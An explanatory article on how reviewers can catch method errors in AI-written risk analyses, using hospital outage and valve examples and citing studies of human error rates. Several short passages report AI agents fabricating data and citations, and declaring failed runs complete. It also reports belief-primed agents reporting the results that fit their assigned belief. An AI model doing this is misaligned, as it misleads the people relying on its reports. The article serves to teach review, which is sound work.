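# Detecting flawed statistics and simulations in AI-written risk analyses

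## What is fluent but wrong quantitative reasoning, and who has to catch it?

Fluent but wrong quantitative reasoning is analysis that reads well and runs without error but uses a statistical or simulation method that does not suit the question. People produced such analyses long before artificial intelligence. AI research assistants plan an analysis, write and run the code, and report the result in prose. They make the problem more pressing because the method, numbers and explanation now come together from one source. Mistakes in risk analysis can be serious because organisations use the results to set financial reserves and safety rules.

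Here is an invented example, a summary that an AI research assistant might deliver to the finance committee of a hospital network:

> The network runs 20 hospitals. Based on incident records, each hospital has a 5% chance of a serious ransomware outage in any year. The emergency fund can pay for four outages a year. We simulated 100,000 years. Five or more outages occurred in 0.26% of them (95% confidence interval 0.23% to 0.29%), or about one year in 390. The fund is adequate, and repeated runs give the same result.

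The committee would see nothing wrong at a glance. The code runs, the bar chart of simulated years has a sensible shape, and the arithmetic is right, since 20 independent chances of 5% do produce five or more outages in 0.26% of years. But the code draws a separate random number for each hospital, which treats the outages as independent. The summary never mentions this assumption, and it is wrong because all 20 hospitals buy their patient-record software from the same supplier. If an attack on that supplier stops all 20 at once in 2% of years, and the hospitals' separate problems make up the rest of each hospital's 5%, the chance of exhausting the fund is 2.0%, or one year in 49, about eight times the figure in the summary.

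| Outages in a year | Summary's method (independent hospitals) | With the shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 52.6% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 33.2% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | 2.0% |
| Average number | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both methods give an average of one outage a year, so a reviewer who compares the average with the incident records will find nothing wrong. Adding the shared supplier to the model even makes years without an outage more common. The error that matters is in the row for five or more outages, which the committee asked about.

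### What a risk analysis contains

A risk analysis estimates how likely harmful events are and how bad they would be, and states how uncertain those estimates are. In the hospital case, the events are outages, the probability is 5% per hospital per year, and the consequence is a bill that the fund may not cover. The uncertainty has two sources. The number of outages varies by chance from year to year, even when the true rate is known. The true rate is also unknown here, because 5% is an estimate from past incidents and attackers change their habits.

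A probability distribution gives the possible values of an uncertain quantity and the probability of each. The table shows two distributions. For a quantity that can take any value, such as a loss in dollars, the distribution is a curve instead of a list, and the far end of the curve (its tail) represents the rare, very large losses.

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a distribution when working it out by hand is impractical. The analyst assigns a distribution to each uncertain input. The computer draws one random value for every input, computes the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. For the hospitals, each round simulates one year by making 20 random draws and counting the outages. The share of rounds with five or more outages is the estimated probability. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, notes in its guidance that the technique can account for correlations between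 inputs. It also counts as a strength that the technique forces analysts to consider how inputs depend on each other. That seems optimistic, because a program that draws every input separately runs without an error message even if the analyst never thought about the shared supplier. PBL's list of weaknesses is more useful to a reviewer. PBL notes that the simulation covers only uncertainties that somebody can express as probabilities, and that there may be no reasonable basis for the input distributions.

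A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided that the model behind it holds. The interval in the hospital summary, 0.23% to 0.29%, reflects only the finite number of simulated years. Simulating a hundred times as many years would make it ten times narrower, but still around the same wrong figure. Intervals from real measurements have limits too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the recent rate of improvement of Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about the rate, but not about whether AI assistance caused the speed-up, which METR had to judge without a controlled experiment.

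A p-value tends to mean less than most readers expect. Suppose the assistant also compared hospitals that train staff to spot malicious email with hospitals that do not, and reported fewer outages in the trained group, with p = 0.03. The 3% is how often a gap at least this large would appear in repeated samples if training made no difference and the model's other assumptions held, not the chance that training is useless. Miao, Pritchard and Zou point out in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) that the p-value also takes the choice of analysis as fixed. If the assistant tried many comparisons and reported the most striking one, the 3% no longer has its usual meaning.

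### Four things that reviewers confuse

When something seems wrong to a reviewer in a report like the hospital summary, it could be an arithmetic slip, a fabricated number, a method error or a defensible choice. Each calls for a different response, and reviewers often waste effort by treating one as another.

A slip is a wrong step in a calculation whose plan is sound, as when the assistant multiplies 20 by 0.05 and writes 10. Slips can have serious consequences. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Still, anyone who redoes the step can find a slip, and nobody disputes it afterwards.

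A fabricated number has no source or computation behind it. In the hospital case, the 5% might come from an incident database that does not exist, or the simulation might have crashed and the assistant might have reported a plausible percentage anyway. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, note that the developers of two automated research systems documented invented citations and fabricated data in the models of the time. They also cite a benchmark of 97 scientific workflows in which, under one of the programs used to run the agents, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message saying that the work was complete. The benchmark tested older models, so the share may well have changed. Catching a fabricated number takes persistence more than statistics, because the reviewer has to trace it back to a document or saved output and check that the source exists.

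The shared supplier example contains a method error. A method error occurs when an analyst uses a statistical or simulation method that does not suit the question or the data, or applies a method wrongly, and the result cannot be trusted because of it. Miao and colleagues gave their reviewers a similar threshold, asking whether a flaw was "serious enough that the reported estimate should not be trusted". Redoing the calculation does not reveal a method error, because every step in the calculation is correct.

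A closely related problem occurs in mathematics. Lean is a program that checks proofs step by step, and if a proof passes, its conclusion follows from its assumptions. But Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case from the theory of gases and other many-particle systems in which Lean accepted a statement that was true only in an empty sense, because the class of functions it referred to contained only the zero function. It was a human reader who noticed the problem. Software tests on a risk model can miss the same kind of error, and risk models usually aren't formally checked at all.

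The remaining category is the defensible choice, where competent analysts could decide differently and get different results. For example, the 5% could come from the last five years of incidents or the last ten. Five years reflect current attackers better, but ten years contain more incidents and so give a steadier estimate. A reviewer may prefer one and ask to see the other, but neither is an error.

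An experiment by Miao and colleagues shows how much defensible choices can change results. They gave AI agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. The instructions were identical except for a short paragraph that assigned the agent a belief for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap among 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same data. The agents' working notes show how this happens. One agent took a negative association in a simple model as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. An agent with the opposite belief found nearly the same association, attributed it to other differences between countries, and adjusted for those.

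Most of these analyses looked acceptable to reviewers. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer passed 137 of 160. In a sample of 40, a majority of three reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training passed 31. Method errors can still be hard to distinguish from defensible choices. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly (0.30 on a chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect agreement), and all of them worked from structured summaries, which would not show a fault in the code. Some disagreement about where a choice becomes an error will remain even among specialists. Non-specialists may raise a false alarm over a matter of preference, or accept a method error because they mistake it for a preference.

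### The domain-adjacent reviewer

The person who has to make these distinctions is often a domain-adjacent reviewer, someone who knows the subject or a related field but is not a specialist in the method. For example, a toxicologist might review a proposed safe exposure limit based on a hierarchical model, which estimates a chemical's effect in many species at once and pulls the estimates for poorly studied species towards the group average. The toxicologist can judge whether the doses are realistic and the animal studies are relevant, but laboratory experience does not prepare them to judge whether the model pulls the estimates so strongly that an unusually sensitive species looks ordinary.

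A policy analyst reading a simulation of losses from cyberattacks may know that half the firms in it rent computers from the same cloud provider. She would spot the error if she knew that the assistant's code ignores this fact, but a polished summary gives her little reason to check the code against what she knows.

The checking tends to fall to people like these because whoever commissions a risk analysis usually works in the field it concerns, and because an AI research assistant may settle on a method only partway through the job, so a manager cannot line up the right specialist in advance. These reasons come from how the work is organised and don't show how many analyses go without a specialist's review. There is better evidence that methods are becoming too complex for their readers to check. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of statistical projects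 and found that the human reviewers often overlooked invalid methods of inference that the AI reviewers caught. It also predicts that AI will speed the spread of complex methods that people cannot easily evaluate in full without AI assistance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Their comments on individual papers included cases where an AI reviewer had pointed out missing statistical analysis, or a problem with ranked data, that the other reviewers had not raised. These comments don't establish how often this happens, but the people who missed the flaws were reviewing for some of the most selective journals in science.

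The growing volume of AI work also makes errors harder to catch. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, but worked fully autonomously in none of the work measured. Both companies build the agents and are describing their own research, so the figures are better evidence of what is possible than of what an insurer or a health agency does today.

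But AI use is spreading well outside those companies. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, while only 27% thought they had adequate training in them. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks the agents had produced output that would take the two researchers months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but even as specialists in these areas they could not keep up. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those for whom AI saves time spent over a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

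No experiment has yet measured how many method errors domain-adjacent reviewers catch in AI-written risk analyses, so the evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from settings such as peer review, attempts to reproduce published studies, and experiments in which people supervise an AI system on other tasks. Findings from each setting need an argument for why they would apply to risk analyses. For instance, *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* used projects by statistics graduate students and can only postulate that practising scientists make similar mistakes.

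Review also matters more in risk analysis than in most published science. If a paper is wrong about a common effect, other researchers can find out fairly soon by collecting new data, but rare disasters happen too seldom for estimates of them to be corrected this way. If the true chance of exhausting the hospital fund is 2.0% a year, the network has an 81% chance of getting through ten years without trouble. At the summary's figure of 0.26%, that chance is 97%, so a decade of experience would barely help the committee tell which figure is right.

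## Which method errors change the answer of a risk analysis?

The most harmful method errors in a risk analysis distort the estimates of rare, severe outcomes but barely change the average. According to *Common spreadsheet mistakes in risk modeling*, a guide from Vose Software, which sells simulation software, models that mishandle uncertain inputs nearly always give about the right average, which people use as a reality check, but the spread around it is badly wrong. The hospital summary had this fault.

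### Two barriers that can fail together

Suppose a chemical tank has a shut-off valve and a relief valve, and bursts only if both fail when needed. Each valve fails with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, both valves fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands.

Dependence is the tendency of failures, or other uncertain quantities, to occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Suppose two valves each fail once in 100 demands, and 10% of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance crew setting both wrongly on the same visit. This common cause disables both valves with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other 90% of failures are independent and coincide with probability (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. The total is 0.00108, or about once in 925 demands, which is about eleven times the 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001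 expected if all failures were independent. Each valve fails once in 100 demands either way, so test records for the separate valves would look the same in both cases.

Engineers call this calculation the beta factor model, after the share β of failures that have a common cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in a handbook on plant risk models that more detailed models have largely replaced it, because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. The NRC still considers it useful where data on common causes are scarce. The assumption matters little when there are only two barriers, because no smaller subset of them could fail together.

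| Assumption | Both of two barriers fail | All of three barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% of failures have a common cause | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% of failures have a common cause | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |
| No assumption about dependence | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 |

Even a 1% share of common-cause failures doubles the risk. The last column shows the effect of adding a third valve of the same kind. If the valves fail independently, the third valve makes the accident 100 times less likely, but if 10% of failures have a common cause, it lowers the risk by only about 7%. The error from assuming independence therefore grows as the system gets more backups.

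The last row comes from a general rule. If two events have probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen is at least max(0, p+q−1) and at most min(p, q). The upper bound holds because both events cannot happen more often than the rarer of the two. The lower bound is above zero only when p+q exceeds 1. For example, two events with probability 0.7 each must overlap at least 40% of the time, because together they cannot fill more than 100%. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the proof and credits the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with showing that nobody can narrow these bounds without information about the dependence. For the two valves, the bounds are 0 and 0.01. At 0.01, the second valve fails every time the first one does, so it adds no protection.

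Analysts usually know a little more than that. If shared suppliers or a shared repair history can only make the valves fail together more often, the lower bound rises to pq, and the range becomes 0.0001 to 0.01. Assuming independence then gives the lowest probability of joint failure consistent with what the analysts know. As an exception, Ferson and colleagues mention a pair of safety systems in which one always activates first and takes all the wear, so the two are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

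A reviewer can worry less about the assumption of independence when any single failure does the harm than when the harm requires several failures at once. If two valves each have a 0.01 probability of failing, the probability that at least one fails is between 0.01 and 0.02 whatever the dependence between them, and assuming independence gives 0.0199.

The same problem affects continuous quantities, such as doses or losses. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplied two uncertain quantities whose distributions were fully specified and asked how often the product would exceed 14. A simulation with independent draws gave 6.5%, but without an assumption about dependence, the answer could be anything from 0 to 25%. A measured correlation would narrow this range but not to a single value, because patterns of dependence with the same correlation can differ in how often extremes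 coincide. So a report that mentions correlations may still understate the worst outcomes.

Analysts often assume that inputs are independent without deciding to. Van Dorp and Duffey reported in *Statistical dependence in risk analysis for project networks using Monte Carlo methods* (1999) that most software for simulating project schedules accepted only the distribution of each task's duration, not how the durations relate. In shipbuilding, one spell of bad weather can delay every outdoor job, but a simulation that draws each duration separately lets fast jobs offset slow ones. In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026), Iskandar calls independence a very common assumption that is rarely scrutinized, even in a family of methods designed for poor information. Typical cases where it fails are parameters that come from the same study, or from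 linked biological effects such as a drug's benefits and side effects.

A reviewer who reads only the prose will rarely find this error, because no sentence in the report is false. In the code, it looks like an ordinary set of random draws. Reviewers find it when they ask what could make these things fail together.

Making no assumption about how failures depend on each other can leave a risk analysis too vague to use. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) analyses a pressure tank whose probability of failure must be no more than 0.0001. Under a mixture of dependence assumptions, the chance that the tank meets this requirement was at least 88%. Under no assumptions, it was between 0 and 100%. The second result is justified but gives the tank's owner little help. Finding out which components share a cause of failure would be more useful than either calculation.

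### How many draws a rare event needs

Suppose the valves really are independent and an AI research assistant estimates the 0.0001 probability of joint failure by simulation. In 10,000 draws, it should see one joint failure on average. About 37% of such runs will contain none, and the assistant will report a risk of zero. Another 37% will contain exactly one and give the correct figure. The rest will contain two or more and give at least twice the correct figure.

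The standard error measures how far a simulated probability typically falls from the value that endless draws would give. For a true probability p and N independent draws, it is

√(p(1−p)/N).

With p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0001, as large as the probability. Reducing it to 10% of the probability takes about a million draws. For rare events, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events seen, so 100 events give about 10%. The hospital simulation had about 260 bad years in 100,000, so its relative error is about 6%.

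The true p in the formula is unknown, so programs use the estimate instead. If a run produces no events, the estimate is zero, and so is the standard error. The report might then state a risk of 0% with an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies perfect precision.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises the agency's risk assessors to run more simulations than they think necessary and to repeat the analysis with separate sequences of random numbers. It also tells them to record the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed matters to a reviewer because a program restarted from the same seed produces identical output. If an AI assistant reports that repeated runs gave the same result, it may only have run the same draws twice.

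Using too few draws is the easiest serious error to spot and fix. If the summary gives the number of draws and the estimated probability, a reader can multiply them to get the number of events behind the estimate. Running more draws fixes the error and takes only computing time, but, as with the hospital summary, it cannot correct a wrong assumption.

### Ignorance treated as a distribution

Analysts often know only a range for an uncertain input. They usually assume a uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely. Ferson objects that this turns a lack of knowledge into knowledge. In his simplest example, a quantity A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, a quantity B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known. A might be the share of a spilled chemical that reaches the groundwater, and B the share of that amount that reaches a well. The product AB must then lie between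 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and nothing more can be concluded about it.

If an analyst instead draws A and B separately from uniform distributions, products near the middle of the range come up much more often than products near the ends, and the chance that the product exceeds 0.18 is only 2.6%. But A might always be 0.4 and B always 0.5, and then the product would always exceed 0.18. The low probability comes entirely from assuming uniform distributions and independence. When Ferson posed the problem to an email list for risk analysts, about two thirds of the 55 who replied gave the range from 0.06 to 0.2, but almost a third proposed a probabilistic method, mostly a simulation with uniform distributions.

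The effect grows with the number of unknown inputs. In *Towards Puffin*, Gray, De Angelis and Ferson (2021) add up five quantities, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that something bad happens if the sum reaches 4.5. A simulation with a million draws, treating the quantities as uniform and independent, puts the risk at 0.000253. But the stated ranges also allow all five quantities to be close to 1 most of the time, so the risk could be much higher. Gray and colleagues partly blame underestimates of this kind for some real disasters, including the flood at Fukushima, which disabled backup generators located in the same place.

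The result of assigning equal probabilities also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Dubois gives the example of someone who knows nothing about life beyond Earth and assigns one half to life and one half to no life. If the same person instead chooses between animal life, plant life only and no life, each option gets one third, and the probability of life rises to two thirds without any new evidence.

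Ferson's paper draws several limits of Monte Carlo methods from problems like these. The methods cannot give an answer without a lot of data, or assumptions in place of data. They cannot carry partial ignorance through a calculation, at least if probabilities mean frequencies. They also cannot guarantee that the chance of exceeding a limit is no larger than a given figure, because a dependence between variables that the analyst has not examined might raise it.

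The fourth limit concerns working backwards from a result to an unknown input, which regulators do when they derive a clean-up target from an acceptable risk. In an example from Vose Software, one cost lies between $0.50 and $1.50 and another between $3.50 and $4.50, so their total lies between $4 and $6. An analyst who knows only the total and the first cost might try to recover the second by drawing a random value for each and subtracting. This gives a range of $2.50 to $5.50, which is too wide because separate draws can pair values that can't occur together, such as a $6 total and a $0.50 first cost.

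The main reply is that these faults lie in particular models and a careful analyst can avoid them. Ferson himself grants that the misuse is the analyst's fault. EPA's principles require assessors to discuss and account for moderate or strong dependence between inputs, and to try a range of assumed dependencies where data are lacking. Simulating dependence is not especially hard. For the two valves, the program first draws whether the maintenance crew made its mistake, then draws the separate failures. Van Dorp and Duffey model project schedules in much the same way, with a shared risk factor such as the weather behind each group of tasks. The engineers then have to judge only how strongly each task responds to its factor, instead of filling in a full table of correlations, which would have 10,000 entries for 100 tasks.

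EPA also asks assessors to separate variability from uncertainty. In the hospital case, variability is the change in outages from year to year, and uncertainty is not knowing the true rate. A two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation handles the two in separate loops. In the valve example, the outer loop picks a value for the unknown common-cause share, and the inner loop simulates failures as if that value were true. If the share could be anything from 0 to 20%, the joint failure probability ranges from 0.0001 to about 0.0021, and the analyst can report that range.

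Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, answer that two-dimensional simulation often needs unjustified assumptions of its own, because someone has to choose the distribution that the outer loop draws from. The choice of simulation can change the result a great deal. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, applied four probabilistic methods to one contaminated site, and the estimates of high-end risk ranged from 2.0 in 10,000 to 3.3 in 1,000, a factor of about 16. The comparison doesn't settle the disagreement, because the method with the lowest estimate allowed for changes in contamination over time, which is a difference in what the model contains as much as in how it treats ignorance.

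Much of the dispute is about what a probability is. Ferson treats it as a frequency, though he admits that most probability theorists had abandoned that view. If a probability is instead a degree of belief, a uniform distribution can fairly state what the analyst thinks, and 2.6% gives the odds at which the analyst would bet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation in this way, to express how unsure its experts are. But Stepanov and Ferson (2024), in *Agent-based models under uncertainty*, still hold that the technique is inappropriate for representing a lack of knowledge.

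A reviewer can assess a uniform distribution without settling this debate, because both sides would object to a report that presents beliefs as measured frequencies. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) warns that precise distributions based on sparse evidence can give a misleading impression of objectivity. A uniform distribution seems defensible if the report labels it a judgement and shows how far the result moves under other reasonable distributions. If the conclusion depends on the uniform shape and the report doesn't mention this, that is a method error. Good presentation makes the error harder to notice. PBL lists "glossy reports" among the pitfalls of Monte Carlo software because the output can look very professional even when the analysis is badly designed.

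### Other errors, and where they show

The table lists these errors and five others that can change a risk estimate. The last column is for a reviewer who starts from a short written summary like the hospital one.

| Method error | Typical effect on the estimate | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Common causes left out | Joint failures and extreme losses look too rare | Only when someone asks for the missing assumption |
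| Too few draws | Rare events come out as zero, or too high or low by chance | In the prose, if it gives the number of draws |
| Range turned into a uniform distribution | Extremes look unlikely without evidence | In the code; the reason for the choice only on asking |
| Tails too thin | The largest losses look far too rare | In the prose if it names the distribution, otherwise only in the code |
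| Zero observed events read as zero risk | A real risk disappears | In the prose |
| Repeated measurements counted as independent | The interval is too narrow | Only when someone asks how many separate units there were |
| Test data leaking into model fitting | The model looks more accurate than it is | Only in the code |
| Averages put through a nonlinear model | The average loss is wrong, and too low if damage rises steeply | Usually only in the code |

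A distribution has thin tails if values far from the average are extremely rare. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the standard example. Suppose annual storm losses average $10 million with a standard deviation of $5 million. Under a normal distribution, losses exceed $30 million once in about 32,000 years. Under a lognormal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, which has a longer tail of large values, they do so once in about 190 years. Yet the loss exceeded in one year out of 20 is nearly the same under both, at $18.2 million and $19.5 million, so it would be hard to tell the two distributions apart from a few decades of records. Statistical tests of fit don't help much here. EPA notes that they are better at rejecting poor fits than at identifying good ones, and that analysts typically know least about the tails.

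Zero observed failures do not prove that a system is safe. If a valve has passed 50 tests without a failure, its failure probability could still be as high as 5.8%, using the one-sided 95% limit from the exact binomial method that Gray and colleagues build into their software. For n tests without a failure, this limit is close to 3/n. At this level of confidence, it takes 299 tests without a failure to show that a valve fails no more than once in 100 demands, and about 30,000 such tests of a pair of valves to show directly that both fail together no more than once in 10,000 demands. These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real demands. A reviewer can see the error in a sentence such as "no failures have occurred, so we excluded this scenario". If the assistant instead computed a rate of zero and the scenario dropped out of the model, the reviewer has to notice that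 the scenario is missing.

Repeated measurements make a dataset look larger than it is. Suppose that the 5% outage rate for the hospitals came from ten years of records on all 20 hospitals, which makes 200 hospital-years. If these records were independent, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points. But they aren't, because one attack on the shared supplier causes outages at all 20 hospitals in the same year. With the supplier risk from the hospital example, the 200 records carry only as much information about the rate as 24 independent ones would, and the standard error is about 4.5 points. The same error occurs when an analyst takes twenty readings from each of a few pumps or patients and counts every reading as a new case. The estimate may be reasonable, but the report greatly understates its uncertainty. Readers can't detect this from the phrase "based on 200 observations"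 without asking how many separate years, pumps or patients the observations came from.

Leakage occurs when the data meant for testing a model have influenced how the analyst built it. Suppose an assistant looking for early warnings of outages screens 1,000 yes-or-no indicators against ten past cases, five with an outage and five without. Even if every indicator is as uninformative as a coin toss, there is a 62% chance that at least one matches all ten cases. That indicator will score 100% if the assistant tests it on some of the same cases, but it will do no better than chance on new ones. The hospital network might then lower its reserve because it trusts a warning that does not work. The assistant may truthfully report that it set some cases aside for testing, but a reviewer can tell only from the code whether it chose the indicator before or after doing so.

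Replacing a varying input with its average can give the wrong average result when the output does not rise in proportion to the input. Suppose a flood wall is two metres high, and the yearly peak water level is one metre in nine years out of ten and three metres in the other. The average peak is 1.2 metres, so a model given only this average predicts no damage. If a flood over the wall costs $50 million, the true average damage is $5 million a year. When each extra unit of input adds less than the last, as with a drug whose extra doses do less and less good, using the average input overstates the average result.

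The same error can affect the two valves. Suppose they are the same make, and after testing, that make's failure probability could still be either 0.001 or 0.019, each equally likely. Both valves share whichever value is true, so the analyst should square each value before averaging, which gives a probability of 0.00018 that both fail. Squaring the average, 0.01, gives only 0.0001. A simulation has the same error if it draws the unknown probability separately for each valve. Vose Software warns against this double sampling because it produces scenarios that cannot exist.

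Drawing one random value where the model needs many can be just as wrong, and it makes the outcome look more uncertain than it is. In another example from Vose Software, 5,000 customers spend an average of $20 each, with a standard deviation of $15. A spreadsheet that draws one amount and multiplies it by 5,000 gives total sales a standard deviation of $75,000. Drawing a separate amount for each customer gives about $1,060, if the customers decide independently. If a recession makes them all cut back together, the right figure is somewhere in between. A summary could describe any of these three models as "a simulation of customer spending".

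## How often did people make these errors before AI?

People made all of these errors long before AI research assistants existed, but nobody seems to have counted how often they occur in a representative sample of risk analyses. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) looked for evidence that quantitative risk assessment does what its users claim, and found very little. Estimates of the human error rate therefore have to rely on counts of errors in published science, exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant, and peer reviews of real risk assessments.

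### Errors in published papers

The largest count covers only p-values that don't match the other numbers reported with them. Psychologists usually report a statistical test as three numbers: a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which set the probability distribution to compare it with) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so a program can check it. Statcheck, written by Epskamp and Nuijten, finds these results in the text of an article, recomputes each p-value and flags any mismatch. Suppose an article reports a t-test with a statistic of 1.90, 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.02. The correct p-value is 0.07. Psychologists usually treat p-values below 0.05 as significant, so this mismatch would count as gross, meaning it may change the conclusion.

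The main scan for these errors is *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten et al., 2016). It covered 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013, with more than 250,000 p-values, according to *Multibridge*, a later paper on statistical software. About half of the articles whose tests statcheck could read had at least one inconsistent p-value, and about 13% had a grossly inconsistent one. In the average article, 10.6% of p-values were inconsistent and 1.6% were grossly inconsistent. The share of inconsistent p-values did not rise over the period.

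These rates vary by journal. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, another automated count, found a gross error in 20.5% of articles and an error of any size in 63.0%. In the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, however, only 23.8% of articles had an error of any size. Statcheck also misses results that are reported incompletely or in an unusual format. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, it could extract tests from only 174 of 220 papers.

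A gross mismatch doesn't prove that a conclusion is wrong. One philosophy article reported a chi-squared statistic of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and p = .002, but statcheck computed p = 1. With one degree of freedom, 9.8 does give p = .002, so the 120 may be a misprint.

Most errors that statcheck finds are closer to slips than to method errors. If an analyst counts twenty readings from one pump as twenty pumps, the p-value will be badly wrong but will still match the test statistic, so statcheck won't flag it.

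Leakage of test data into model fitting is a method error that has passed peer review in many fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. This count doesn't show what share of papers have leakage, because they gathered only reviews that had found it. They also re-examined studies that predict civil wars. Complex machine-learning models had seemed much better at this than logistic regression, a far older statistical method, but the advantage largely disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

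Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 AI research papers from two leading conferences and a journal for errors. One copy of the model listed mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and tables that contradict the text. A second copy removed doubtful items and marked the remaining mistakes as potentially substantive if they might change a result or mislead a reader. The average paper had 4.66 flagged mistakes. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had at least one mistake marked as potentially substantive.

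To test the checker, Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 flagged items themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the 316 items came from papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

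Most of the mistakes were minor, but in one paper on control problems, the proof divided one probability distribution by another in a case where that ratio does not exist, which invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. The count is a poor measure of method errors in data analysis, because Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore experimental design choices. It is also not purely a human baseline. Flagged mistakes per paper at NeurIPS, one of the conferences, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and by then many authors could have been using AI to write or calculate. The figures from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, around four mistakes per paper, are a better comparison.

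### Seven teams and one ammonia store

A more direct test is to have several teams of risk analysts assess the same plant. In the ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven teams from six European countries analysed an ammonia store with refrigerated and pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and unloading points for ships and trucks. The teams included government bodies, consultants and universities. They read the same documents, visited the site and questioned its staff. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results.

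Six of the teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. For some accidents, the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The coordinators then set common values for some basic inputs, such as the length of pipe to consider, the hours of use and the number of deliveries per year, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, calculated from the published frequencies.

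| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Median of all eleven accidents | 150 | 44 |

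Much of the initial spread came from different assumptions about the plant rather than from statistics. For another 4-inch pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 5 to 1,500 metres, and only some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe stood empty. Lauridsen and colleagues blame this partly on ambiguously worded scenarios and the limited involvement of the plant's staff. They describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. This slightly understates the spread, because the estimates they report for the ship's arm and the truck's tank still differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The gap for the truck's tank grew after one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

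The remaining differences came mainly from the failure data and from which causes each team included. Some teams took different failure rates from the same source. The highest estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that split the accident into four causes: mechanical rupture, the truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published data existed only for mechanical rupture, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate.

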